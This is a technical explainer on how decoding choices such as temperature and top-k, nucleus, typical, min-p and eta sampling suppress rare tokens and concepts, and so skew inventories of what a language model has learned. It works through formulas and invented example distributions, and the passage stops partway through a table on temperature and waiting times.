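# How temperature and truncation sampling hide the low-probability tail of a language model's knowledge

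## How text is drawn from a language model, and what counts as its tail

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every possible next piece of text, the probability that it comes next. To generate text, something must then pick one piece, append it and pass the longer text back to the model. The rules for picking are called the decoder. They involve no learning and fit in a few lines of code, but they determine which pieces can ever appear in the output.

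Researchers can study what a model has absorbed from its training text by having it write thousands of passages and listing what appears in them. The list reflects the model's own probabilities only if the decoder doesn't change them, and most decoders do. A truncation filter sets the probabilities of some possible next pieces of text to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and a value below one shifts probability toward the likelier pieces. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes using both as the norm in deployed chat systems. Both affect rare outcomes most, and these make up much of a large model's knowledge.

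### From scores to whole texts

The pieces of text are tokens: short words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of them or more. At each step the network condenses the text so far into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and every token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length. The inner product of the two is that token's raw score, or logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and only the differences between them matter, since adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

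p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

A language model has a tail because an exponential is never zero, which gives every token in the vocabulary some probability in every context, even where it would be absurd.

The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

P(w₁ … w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁ … w_T₋₁)

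One of the tokens is a symbol that ends the text. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) points out that without this symbol, the probabilities of all finite texts could not sum to one. There are far too many possible texts to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Aboulalaâ counts roughly 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens each, but a hundred next-token distributions are enough to work out the probability of any one of them.

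Ancestral sampling is the plainest decoder there is. It draws each token from the model's full next-token distribution, at temperature one and with no filter. It also reproduces the model's distribution over whole texts exactly, and the proof takes two lines:

Prob(the sampler writes w₁ … w_T) = Prob(it draws w₁) × Prob(it draws w₂ after w₁) × …

= p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … = P(w₁ … w_T)

The first line is the chain rule, which holds for any random procedure. The second holds because the sampler draws every token from the model's own probabilities. Both are exact. So as the number of ancestral samples grows, the share with any given property, such as mentioning Haydn or containing a recipe, converges to the probability the model gives that property. Any change to the next-token probabilities makes the second line false. Aboulalaâ therefore recommends ancestral sampling for studying the model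 itself, but explains at length why people who just want good prose avoid it.

A language model's distribution over texts depends on the prompt. For example, the distribution given only the marker that opens a new document differs from the one given half a sentence about opera. Ancestral sampling draws exactly from the model's distribution for the given prompt.

### The model's distribution is not that of its training data

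Ancestral sampling, which applies no filter, draws text from the distribution that the fitted model defines, including its mistakes, so the samples are not a representative sample of the training corpus. Aboulalaâ complains that many accounts use the same letter P for the model's distribution, the observed distribution of the corpus, and the unknown distribution of the language. Training moves the model toward the corpus by raising the probability it gives to the texts there. It cannot make the two match exactly, and an exact match would be useless, because the corpus gives zero probability to every sentence it does not contain.

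The gap in the tail is hard to measure on natural language because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by creating a language with known probabilities. They trained a GPT-2-type model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the target language. They then trained new models on a million sentences drawn from it, and scored another 500,000 sentences with both the original model and the new ones. The new models gave most sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew as the sentences got rarer. They also gave too much probability to rare sequences that the researchers had deliberately garbled. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not remove it.

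These models were small compared with today's, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over. The direction of the effect is still a useful warning, particularly because some of the new models had the same architecture as the target, which should have made the task easy. An item that makes up one millionth of the training text may well make up less than one millionth of an unfiltered sample.

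### Inventories, and which model they describe

An inventory is a list, with counts, of the topics, words or facts in a set of sampled texts. Its coverage is the number or share of distinct items that appear in the samples. To build an inventory for *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen open-weight models short openings that name no subject, such as "Actually,", and collected 16,000 texts from each. Another language model labelled every text with a category and a subcategory, and the counts of those labels made up the inventory. It had 123 categories with at least 50 texts each, which together held 98.6% of all texts.

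Kwon and Zou take this inventory mainly to audit models. A developer who tests a model only with prompts written for particular tasks may miss harmful, biased or private material that the model produces unasked. An inventory can also give hints about the training data, but it does not measure skill. The GPT-OSS models wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of their texts, the lowest rate of any family Kwon and Zou tested, though these models are not necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. Kwon and Zou sampled at temperature one but added a filter that keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Their sampling was therefore not quite ancestral, and their counts describe the models and the filter together.

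An inventory also depends heavily on which stage of training the sampled model comes from. A base model has learned only to predict text. A post-trained model is the same model after further training to act as an assistant, usually by imitating sample answers and being rewarded for preferred ones. Ancestral sampling draws exactly from either model's distribution, but the two distributions differ. In the standard mathematical account of reward training, which Aboulalaâ sets out, the ideal result multiplies the earlier model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the earlier one. With finite rewards, that factor is never zero. Ideal post-training of this kind can therefore make answers rarer but not impossible, whereas a truncation filter makes the tokens it removes impossible at the step where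 it acts.

The suppression from post-training can still be severe. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of next tokens open to a model at each step by taking the exponential of the average entropy (entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is). Post-training cut this number by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. They too kept a filter on, at 90%. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on factual questions, drawing ten answers to each. All ten answers were equivalent for 1.0% of the questions with the base model and for 28.5% with the post-trained model. The rate was much lower in some other post-trained families, such as 1.0% for a Mistral model, so the loss depends on who did the training and how.

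The most telling result for inventories comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its post-training, with sixteen answers per prompt on fifteen tasks. The final reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's semantic diversity (the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt), and the final chat version kept 34%. Variety of wording held steady or rose. On a story-writing task, the reasoning version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone judging such a model by its vocabulary would conclude that post-training had widened its range. The absolute figures partly reflect the decoder settings (temperature 0.6 and a filter at 95%), but these were the same at every stage.

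*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the narrowing of outputs back to base models, which under certain prompts already settle on the same favoured outputs that instruction training later amplifies. Yang and colleagues similarly found that starting a base model's answer with a short assistant-style phrase reduced the number of plausible continuations. A base model's distribution is wide for some prompts and narrow for others, so the breadth of an inventory drawn from it depends on the prompts the researcher chose.

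### Rare tokens, rare texts and rare concepts

A tail consists of the many outcomes that each have low probability. The word is ambiguous for language models because "outcomes" can refer to at least three things, and their tails behave quite differently.

At each step of generation, a handful of tokens usually hold most of the probability, and tens of thousands of others share the rest. Truncation filters act only on this token-level tail. They compare next-token probabilities and have no information about what the finished text will be about.

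Every long text is improbable as a whole. If a model has the equivalent of three equally likely options per token on average, a typical text of 200 tokens has a probability of about one in 10^95, whether it is a routine weather report or a treatise on bell-ringing. The most probable text is also atypical. Meister and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but in practice nobody will ever see it, because almost all the probability lies with mixed sequences of roughly sixty heads. Similarly, individually improbable sentences together make up a significant share of the total probability in language, and LeBrun and colleagues expect that new samples of text would still contain unseen sentences even if we had far more training text than anyone has now. A text's low probability is therefore almost no evidence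 that its content is unusual.

Inventories are about concepts, and a concept's probability is a sum. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the formula for the probability of a meaning c given a prompt x:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over all texts s that express c

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The first two answers mean the same thing, so Paris has 90% of the probability even though no single string has more than half. Kuhn and colleagues group texts only when each implies the other. An inventory of composers needs a looser grouping, in which every text that mentions Haydn counts toward Haydn. One text can then count toward many concepts, so the concepts' probabilities need not sum to one.

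When concepts are treated as sums over texts, a list of the rarest tokens in a model's output would be a poor guide to the rarest concepts it writes about. A rare token may carry no concept. It may be a misspelling, a stray bracket, or "albeit" where nearly everyone would write "though", and filtering it out removes nothing from an inventory of topics. A rare concept may also consist entirely of common tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses the example of "black hole", which shares its first token with "black coffee".

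### Choice points

Because filters work on tokens and inventories count concepts, a filter damages an inventory at choice points, the steps in a text that determine which name, fact or topic appears. Suppose a model has written "The concert opened with a symphony by" and the next token will determine which composer the sentence names. Most of the probability goes to Mozart, Beethoven, Haydn and a few others. A little goes to Louise Farrenc, who wrote three symphonies in the 1840s, and to dozens of composers about as well known as she is. If the filter removes her name here, no later step in the sentence can bring it back. Later choices of wording, such as "which the audience received warmly" or "to warm applause", don't affect a list of composers.

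Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for such steps experimentally in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). At each token of an answer from GPT-3.5, they swapped in every alternative that had at least a 5% chance and let the model finish the text thirty times from each. In one case the question depended on identifying an actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th, where the model had to name the actress, it wrote "Mia" (for Mia Sara) rather than "Robin", and nearly every continuation after that ended in the same wrong answer. The frequency of such abrupt turns varied by task, from none in a coin-flip puzzle to 63% of the answers in a task about the last letters of names. The experiment shows that single tokens can decide content, but because of the 5% floor it did not test the improbable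 alternatives that filters remove.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that in step-by-step reasoning text, only a minority of tokens come from a spread-out distribution, and these often occur where the text could go in different directions. For most tokens, the choice is nearly settled. But the spread of a distribution doesn't always show how much the choice matters. A model may split its probability between "however" and "but" when either would do, or give "Mozart" a probability close to 1 when that word determines a factual claim.

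Names usually take more than one token, but evidence from Gong and colleagues suggests that the first token often determines the rest. They gave five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters an indirect clue to a concept of two to four tokens, together with the concept's first token, and let the models continue. The continuation matched the remaining tokens exactly in 89.9% of cases. The clue helped, so the figure would be lower in open-ended writing. "Louise" is one exception, because many people have that name and the surname remains uncertain after a model has written it. A word or passage is reachable under a decoder, in a given context, only if every token in it survives the filters. *Lost in Sampling* (Awad, Conde and colleagues, 2026) defines reachability the same way for words of several tokens.

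### How small losses compound, and how much of that matters

A filter that keeps 97% of the probability sounds harmless. Suppose it keeps exactly that share at every step, and ask what fraction of 200-token ancestral samples it could have produced. Whatever the text so far, an ancestral draw lands among the kept tokens with probability 0.97, and it has to do so 200 times running:

0.97^200 ≈ 0.0023

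Only about 0.2% of the model's own texts contain no tokens that the filter would have removed, and the average text contains six. The percentage is very sensitive to both the length of the text and the share kept.

| Share kept at each step | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 97% | 22% | 0.2% | about 1 in 4 million |
| 95% | 8% | about 1 in 29,000 | about 7 in a trillion |

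Aboulalaâ uses the same arithmetic to argue for filters. If 3% of the probability at each step goes to implausible tokens, a text of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain at least one, and the model conditions every later token on that mistake.

A constant 97% is a simplification, because many filters remove almost nothing when the model is nearly sure of the next token. If only 40 of the 200 steps lose 3% and the others lose nothing, the surviving fraction is 0.97^40, or about 30%. For long texts, a filter still rules out a large part of what the model would have written under most settings.

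Most of the excluded texts have a reachable paraphrase, such as one that says "though" where the original had "albeit", so it does not follow that 99.8% of the concepts are gone. When the filter rescales the remaining probabilities, the surviving texts gain the probability that the excluded ones had. If the filter keeps 97% of the probability at each of 200 steps, each surviving text becomes about 440 times as likely.

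To put invented numbers on the composer example, suppose each text has 200 tokens and names one composer, whose name is a single token. At the naming step, twelve famous composers have 97% of the probability, and sixty lesser-known ones share the other 3%, at 0.05% each. Suppose also that the filter removes 3% of the probability at each of the other 199 steps, whichever composer the text names. Those steps then reduce the probability of every composer's texts by the same proportion, and rescaling restores it, so only the naming step changes how often each composer appears. There the filter removes all sixty lesser-known composers, and a famous composer's share rises only slightly, from q to q/0.97.

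So the filter excludes 99.8% of the texts, 3% of the mentions of composers, and 60 of the 72 names. This matters little to a researcher interested in proportions, but one who wants to know which composers the model can name has lost five-sixths of the list. Drawing more samples does not recover the missing names. In 10,000 ancestral samples, each minor composer would appear about five times, and the chance of missing any particular one is below 1%. With the filter, none of them appears even in ten million samples.

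Real text differs from this sketch in two ways, which have opposite effects. First, a filter deletes a name only in a particular context. After "a symphony by the French composer Louise", Farrenc may be the most likely continuation, and if the model reaches such contexts often enough, her name stays in the inventory at a reduced count. That would be suppression of the concept, even though it results from deletions at single steps. Second, the sketch assumes that the remaining 199 steps treat all composers alike, which surely understates the filter's effect on obscure ones. A passage about Farrenc is likely to mention her publisher, her pupils and her chamber works, which are all about as obscure as she is, and at each mention the filter can turn the text back toward something better known.

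## What top-k, nucleus, typical and min-p sampling delete

The composer example left the filter unnamed. Whether Louise Farrenc's name survives the naming step depends on which filter is running, on its setting, and on how the model spreads probability over all the other names. If S is the set of tokens that a filter keeps at a step, and Z is their total probability, the rescaled probabilities are:

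p′(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in S, and 0 otherwise

Filters differ only in how they choose S. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) count roughly a dozen in use and note that nearly all of them rank the vocabulary from most to least likely and keep everything above a cutoff. Given any two of these filters, one's set therefore contains the other's at every step. They logged almost a billion cutoffs and found no exception. Most filters therefore differ only in how far down the ranking they cut.

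### The four rules

Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens:

S = the k tokens with the highest p(v)

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) credit top-k sampling to several earlier papers, starting with work on story generation by Angela Fan and colleagues in 2018. Common values of k are 40 and 50. Holtzman and colleagues object that no single k suits every step. A small k removes most of the reasonable words in contexts where hundreds would fit, while a large k keeps dozens of unsuitable words where only one or two fit.

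Their own filter, nucleus sampling (also called top-p), keeps a fixed share of the probability:

S = the smallest set of tokens with Σ p(v) ≥ p

Nucleus sampling keeps more tokens when the model is less sure of the next one. Holtzman and colleagues put the usual number between one and a thousand. The probability threshold is most often 0.9 or 0.95, and Aboulalaâ describes nucleus sampling as the default in deployed chat systems.

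Typical sampling needs two definitions. A token's surprisal is −log p(v), which is low for likely tokens and high for unlikely ones. The entropy H of a distribution is the average surprisal of a token drawn from it:

H = Σ p(v) × (−log p(v))

Meister and colleagues, who introduced typical sampling, argue that people avoid words that are too predictable as well as words that are too surprising. The method therefore ranks tokens by the distance between their surprisal and the entropy, |−log p(v) − H|, and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches τ. It can drop the most likely token, so the set it keeps need not contain, or be contained in, the set another filter keeps.

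Min-p sampling sets a floor that moves with the probability of the likeliest token:

S = all tokens with p(v) ≥ b × p_max

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) recommends a b between 0.05 and 0.1. With b at 0.1, a token survives if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token. The paper notes that an earlier method, contrastive decoding, already included the same threshold but also needed a second, weaker model.

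### Four small distributions

The rules are easiest to compare on invented distributions, where anyone can check the sums.

- Peaked: one token at 0.90, three more at 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, and 300 tokens at 0.0001 each.
- Even: 1,000 tokens at 0.001 each.
- One favourite: one token at 0.3 and 700 tokens at 0.001 each.
- Composers: the naming step from the earlier example, with twelve equally likely famous names sharing 0.97 and sixty lesser-known ones at 0.0005 each.

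| Tokens kept | Peaked (of 304) | Even (of 1,000) | One favourite (of 701) | Composers (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 1 | 900 | 601 | 12 |
| Typical, τ = 0.9 | 1 | 900 | 701 | 12 |
| Typical, τ = 0.6 | 1 | 600 | 600 | 8 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 12 |

In the peaked distribution, nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps only the top token, which reaches that threshold alone. Min-p also keeps only the top token, whose probability sets the floor at 0.09, above the runner-up's 0.04. Top-k keeps all four of the likelier tokens but fills its other 46 places from the 300 rare ones. The choice of those 46 is arbitrary, since all 300 are equally likely and software usually breaks ties by a token's position in the vocabulary. If the three runners-up are real alternatives and the 300 are noise, a filter should keep four tokens, but nucleus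 and min-p keep one and top-k keeps fifty.

On the even distribution, top-k deletes 95% of the probability and raises each remaining token to twenty times its original probability. Nucleus sampling deletes 100 tokens that are exactly as likely as the 900 it keeps. Min-p deletes nothing, because its floor has dropped to 0.0001.

In the "one favourite" distribution, typical sampling can delete the most likely token. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.7 × 6.91, or about 5.20. The favourite's surprisal of 1.20 is 4.0 away from the entropy, while the rare tokens' 6.91 is only 1.7 away, so the rare tokens rank first. With τ at 0.6, typical sampling keeps 600 rare tokens and deletes the favourite, despite its 30% probability. With τ at 0.9, the 700 rare tokens together hold only 0.7, so typical sampling also keeps the favourite and deletes nothing. Min-p, with a floor of 0.03,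 keeps the favourite and deletes all 700 rare tokens, which together hold 70% of the probability.

No filter deletes the most tokens in every case. Min-p keeps every token of the even distribution but deletes all but one in the "one favourite" case, even though the rare tokens have the same probability, 0.001, in both. Whether a filter keeps a rare name therefore depends on the shape of the whole distribution, not only on the name's own probability. For the composers, the crude fixed count of top-k happens to work best. Top-k 50 keeps 38 of the sixty lesser-known names, while nucleus and min-p keep none.

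Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens but may delete any share of the probability. Nucleus sampling deletes at most 1 − p of the probability at each step, and typical sampling at most 1 − τ, but either may delete any number of tokens. Min-p limits neither the number of tokens deleted nor their total probability, and guarantees only that each deleted token is much less likely than the most likely token.

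### The same filters on real text

At most steps in real text, the distribution is peaked, with most of the probability on a few tokens. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, logged how many tokens each filter kept while ten models wrote long texts. At temperature one, the median was two tokens for nucleus sampling at 0.9 and one for min-p at 0.1. Averages are much higher because a minority of steps are very flat, with probability spread over many tokens. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, used different models and human-written text, and report an average of 86 tokens for nucleus sampling at 0.9. The filters keep mostly the same tokens at peaked steps and differ more at flat ones, where the choice of token is more likely to determine which name or topic appears in the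 text.

A model's probabilities can be fairly peaked even when many next words seem possible. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate an uncertain choice with a fantasy story that breaks off after "The battle that ensued". At temperature one, their model gives "was" 70.3%, "lasted" 9.5%, "between" 6.2%, "left" 4.5% and "would" 3.2%. Here, min-p at 0.1 keeps two words, and nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps four. They used the example to show how min-p preserves variety at temperature three, where the probabilities are far more even, so this result does not contradict their claim. But it shows that min-p does not necessarily preserve variety at temperature one.

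Garcés Arias and colleagues ran five open models over novels, news reports and Wikipedia articles, and checked at each position whether the filter would have kept the token the human writer used. Top-k 50 would have deleted that token 8.1% of the time, and nucleus sampling at 0.9 would have deleted it 8.8% of the time. Typical sampling at 0.9 was within 0.1 percentage points of nucleus sampling in every model. Meister and colleagues had already noted that the two methods keep the same tokens when entropy is low. At a τ of 0.2, which Meister and colleagues also tried, typical sampling would have deleted 54.9% of the writers' tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban found that at this setting it dropped the model's most likely token on 8.8% of steps.

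These averages understate how much an inventory loses, because content words, such as nouns and verbs, carry the names and topics. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-k 50 would have deleted 24.4% of the tokens in content words and only 2.7% of those in function words such as "the" and "of". At k = 10 the figures were 42.4% and 12.0%. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a stronger model would probably rank more of the writers' words near the top. The gap seems likely to remain, though, because grammar restricts the choice of function words far more than that of content words.

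Two filters with similar averages can still produce different texts. Khanbayov and Kurban ran min-p at 0.05 and nucleus sampling at 0.95 on 200 school mathematics problems, using one small model and the same random draws for both. The two texts stay identical until a draw lands on a token that only one filter keeps. 73% of the pairs of texts had diverged within 256 tokens, and 93.5% within 1,024. Yet accuracy barely differed within the pairs of filters for which the researchers also measured it. A benchmark score is therefore very weak evidence of which words a filter has made impossible.

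### Two tests for a filter

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, proposed two principles for judging what a filter deletes. They idealise a model's next-token distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a small, nearly uniform error that gives no single word much probability. They assume this error is smallest where the distribution is most spread out.

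Under the absolute probability principle, a filter should not delete a word that has a high probability, because the layer is too thin for error alone to have made the word that probable. The relative probability principle covers steps where every word is improbable, and under it a filter should delete a word only if its probability is also low compared with the rest of the distribution.

Nucleus sampling can delete sensible continuations when one token is very likely. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. At a setting of 0.95, the filter keeps only "is" and deletes every other token, including "'s", "was" and "isn" (the start of "isn't"). When a document opens with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so the same setting deletes every alternative. The model then can't open a document with "Donald Duck" or "Donald Knuth", whatever it has learned about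 them.

In the worst case, nucleus sampling can delete a word with a probability of up to 1 − p, which is 5% at a setting of 0.95. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2,500 times an even share. The same kind of limit is easy to work out for the other filters:

- Top-k can delete a word with a probability of at most 1/(k + 1), since k others must be at least as likely. For k = 50 that is just under 2%.
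- Min-p can delete a word with a probability of just under b/(1 + b), which is about 9% for b = 0.1 and nearly 5% for b = 0.05.

So min-p does little better than nucleus sampling on this test, and both do worse than top-k 50. After "My name", the min-p floor would be 0.096 at the first setting and 0.048 at the second. The alternatives to "is" have a combined probability of only 0.04, so min-p would delete them all too. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) gives the general condition for truncation to leave only one token. Under nucleus sampling, the top token must have a probability of at least p, and under min-p, it must be more than 1/b times as likely as the runner-up.

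Top-k clearly fails the relative test, because in the even distribution it deletes 950 words that are exactly as likely as the fifty it keeps. Min-p passes in that case but fails in the "one favourite" case, where it deletes 700 words that are much less likely than the favourite but about as likely as each other.

The simplest filter that passes the absolute test has a fixed floor. Hewitt and colleagues call it epsilon-sampling:

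S = all tokens with p(v) > ε

With ε at 0.0009, epsilon-sampling keeps exactly the four most likely tokens of the peaked distribution. It fails the relative test when a distribution is flat enough. After "The" at the start of a text, nucleus sampling with GPT-2 keeps over ten thousand words, and ε would have to be impractically small to keep as many. If 10,000 tokens had a probability of 0.0001 each, epsilon-sampling at 0.0009 would delete all of them, and the software would have to fall back on some default, such as keeping only the most likely token.

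Eta-sampling is Hewitt and colleagues' answer to both tests. It lowers the floor when the distribution is spread out:

S = all tokens with p(v) > η, where η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−H))

Here exp(−H) is one divided by the effective number of next tokens, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. With ε at 0.0009, √ε is 0.03, so the floor stays at 0.0009 until the effective number passes 33, then falls in inverse proportion to that number. The floor is 0.00003 for 1,000 equally likely tokens and 0.000003 for 10,000, so eta-sampling keeps them all. The composers' effective number is about 14, so the floor stays at 0.0009 and eta-sampling removes the sixty lesser-known names, which have a probability of 0.0005 each. An ε of 0.0003 would keep all 72 names.

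Data from Garcés Arias and colleagues support fixed and entropy-based floors. In each of their five models, both epsilon- and eta-sampling had a setting that kept fewer tokens on average than nucleus sampling at 0.9 but deleted 23 to 38% fewer of the tokens that human writers had used. With Falcon2-11B, for example, epsilon-sampling kept 39 tokens on average and deleted 6.2% of the writers' choices, while nucleus sampling kept 53 and deleted 10.1%.

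Among all filters that keep the same average number of tokens, a fixed floor keeps the most probability on average across all steps, because swapping any kept token for a deleted one, in whatever context, means swapping a likelier token for a less likely one. But a fixed floor cuts most at the flat steps where a text picks a name or a subject, and an inventory depends heavily on those steps. Eta-sampling is therefore better than a fixed floor for an inventory, though both still deleted 4 to 5% of the writers' tokens at their least restrictive settings.

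Hewitt and colleagues also found that nucleus sampling did better when a prompt listed countries with their capitals. It allowed only the correct next capital, while epsilon- and eta-sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. The researchers suggest that nucleus sampling may be better for answering questions. The absolute principle keeps plausible wordings and other Donalds, but it also keeps wrong capitals if their probability is high enough. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that filters of this kind, including their own, could remove a model's ability to talk about names and topics that are already rare.

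### Newer ways to set the cutoff

Several later filters derive the cutoff from the whole distribution. P-less sampling, by Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, has no setting to choose:

S = all tokens with p(v) ≥ Σ p(u)², summed over the whole vocabulary

The sum is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token, and its negative logarithm is the collision entropy. The sum never exceeds the probability of the most likely token, so at least one token always survives, which Tan and colleagues consider an advantage over filters that need a fallback. But the sum is also the average probability of a token drawn from the distribution, so p-less sampling applies a strict standard and deletes every token less likely than that average. Suppose 500 tokens have a probability of 0.0011 each and another 500 have 0.0009. The threshold is 0.00101, so the filter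 deletes half the tokens, which hold 45% of the probability, because of an almost meaningless difference.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025) object in *Top-H Decoding* that min-p sets its floor from the top token's probability alone, so two distributions with equal peaks get the same floor however different the rest may be. Their method, top-H, limits the entropy of the kept set. It adds tokens in descending order of probability, rescaling the set and computing its entropy after each addition. It stops before that entropy exceeds a fraction α of the full distribution's, normally 0.4. The peaked distribution has an entropy of 0.62, so the limit is 0.25. The top two tokens have an entropy of 0.18 and a third would raise it to 0.27, so top-H keeps two.

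Top-H cuts flat distributions heavily. The entropy of n equally likely tokens is log n, so top-H keeps at most n^0.4 of them, which is 15 out of 1,000.

| Tokens kept | Peaked (of 304) | Even (of 1,000) | Even (of 10,000) | One favourite (of 701) | Composers (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 4 | 1,000 | none (fallback) | 701 | 12 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 701 | 12 |
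| P-less | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 12 |
| Top-H, α = 0.4 | 2 | 15 | 39 | 130 | 2 |

Top-H removes ten of the twelve famous composers along with the sixty obscure ones. It was designed to keep text coherent at high temperatures, and a small set of candidates helps with that.

Two other recent filters work on the raw scores, or logits. Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest one, so it keeps the same tokens at every temperature (La Rosa, 2026, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*). With n = 1, it kept a median of one token in Roush and colleagues' logs. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) cuts off the sorted logits where they drop sharply. After the prompt "The next word could be", it kept eight tokens, fewer than the filters it was compared with.

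### Filters in a stack

Decoders often apply several filters in sequence. Aboulalaâ gives the usual order as temperature, top-k and then nucleus, and notes that the order affects the result even though it is only a convention. In practice, the first filter rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, and the second works from the rescaled numbers. If both used the model's original probabilities, combining two filters that keep the top-ranked tokens would leave the smaller of their two sets.

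*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* describes the effect for top-k followed by nucleus sampling, the default order in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models. Once top-k has rescaled its k tokens, nucleus sampling needs only a share p of their total, m_k, where it would otherwise need a share p of everything:

S = the smallest set of tokens with Σ p(v) ≥ p × m_k

In the "one favourite" distribution, top-k 50 keeps 50 tokens and nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps 601 when each is used alone. When nucleus sampling follows top-k, only 16 tokens remain, because the fifty tokens hold 0.349 of the original probability and nucleus sampling keeps only enough of them to reach nine-tenths of that, or 0.3141. Min-p avoids this problem when it follows top-k, because rescaling doesn't change the ratio of each token's probability to the favourite's. Nguyen and colleagues still advise against combining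 min-p with other filters, since people have tuned each filter's settings for use on its own.

Applying top-k before nucleus sampling can remove rare names that a higher nucleus setting was meant to keep. Raising the nucleus setting to 0.99 keeps 40 of the 60 lesser-known composers, but only 19 remain if a top-k limit of 50 runs first. That top-k limit alone would have kept 38.

Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that generation software can apply inherited default settings on top of the one a researcher specifies, making the total truncation stricter than the reported setting suggests. This happened in their own main experiment. Defaults can also come with the model. La Rosa notes that the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sets the temperature to 0.6. To get ancestral sampling, a researcher therefore has to set both the nucleus threshold and the temperature to 1 and explicitly switch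 off every other filter.

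## What lowered temperature does to rare items

The temperature of 0.6 in Llama's configuration file deletes nothing on its own. With a temperature T, the softmax formula becomes:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

*A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) credits temperature sampling to 1985 work by Ackley and colleagues. A temperature below one widens the gaps between logits, but no token's probability reaches zero.

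### The odds rule

In the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, the denominators cancel:

p_T(a) / p_T(b) = exp((z_a − z_b) / T) = (p(a) / p(b))^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Odds of 1,000 to 1 become about 19,300 to 1 at T = 0.7 and a million to 1 at T = 0.5. The ranking of tokens never changes, and equally likely tokens stay equally likely, so temperature has no effect on the earlier distribution of 1,000 equally likely tokens.

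At T = 0.5, each token's new probability is p(v)² / Σ p(u)². This is lower than p(v) exactly when p(v) is below Σ p(u)², which is also the cutoff in p-less sampling. A temperature of 0.5 therefore lowers the probability of the same tokens that p-less sampling would delete.

Temperature also sets no limit on how much probability the rare tokens can lose at a step, unlike the nucleus threshold. In the "one favourite" distribution, 700 rare tokens together hold 70% of the probability at T = 1, 17% at T = 0.7 and 0.8% at T = 0.5.

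### Waiting times

If an item appears in a share q of independent texts, it takes 1/q texts on average to see it once. The chance of not seeing it in n texts is (1 − q)^n, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3/q texts. For an item with a probability of 1%, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is about 300 samples in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*.

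In the composer example, each of the twelve famous composers is about 162 times as likely as each of the sixty lesser-known ones. With temperature alone and no filter, the naming step changes as follows:

| Temperature | Odds, famous to lesser-known | Share of all sixty lesser-known | Average wait for a given lesser-known composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 to 1 | 3% | 2,000 texts |
| 0.8 | 576 to 1 | 0.9% | 7,000 texts |
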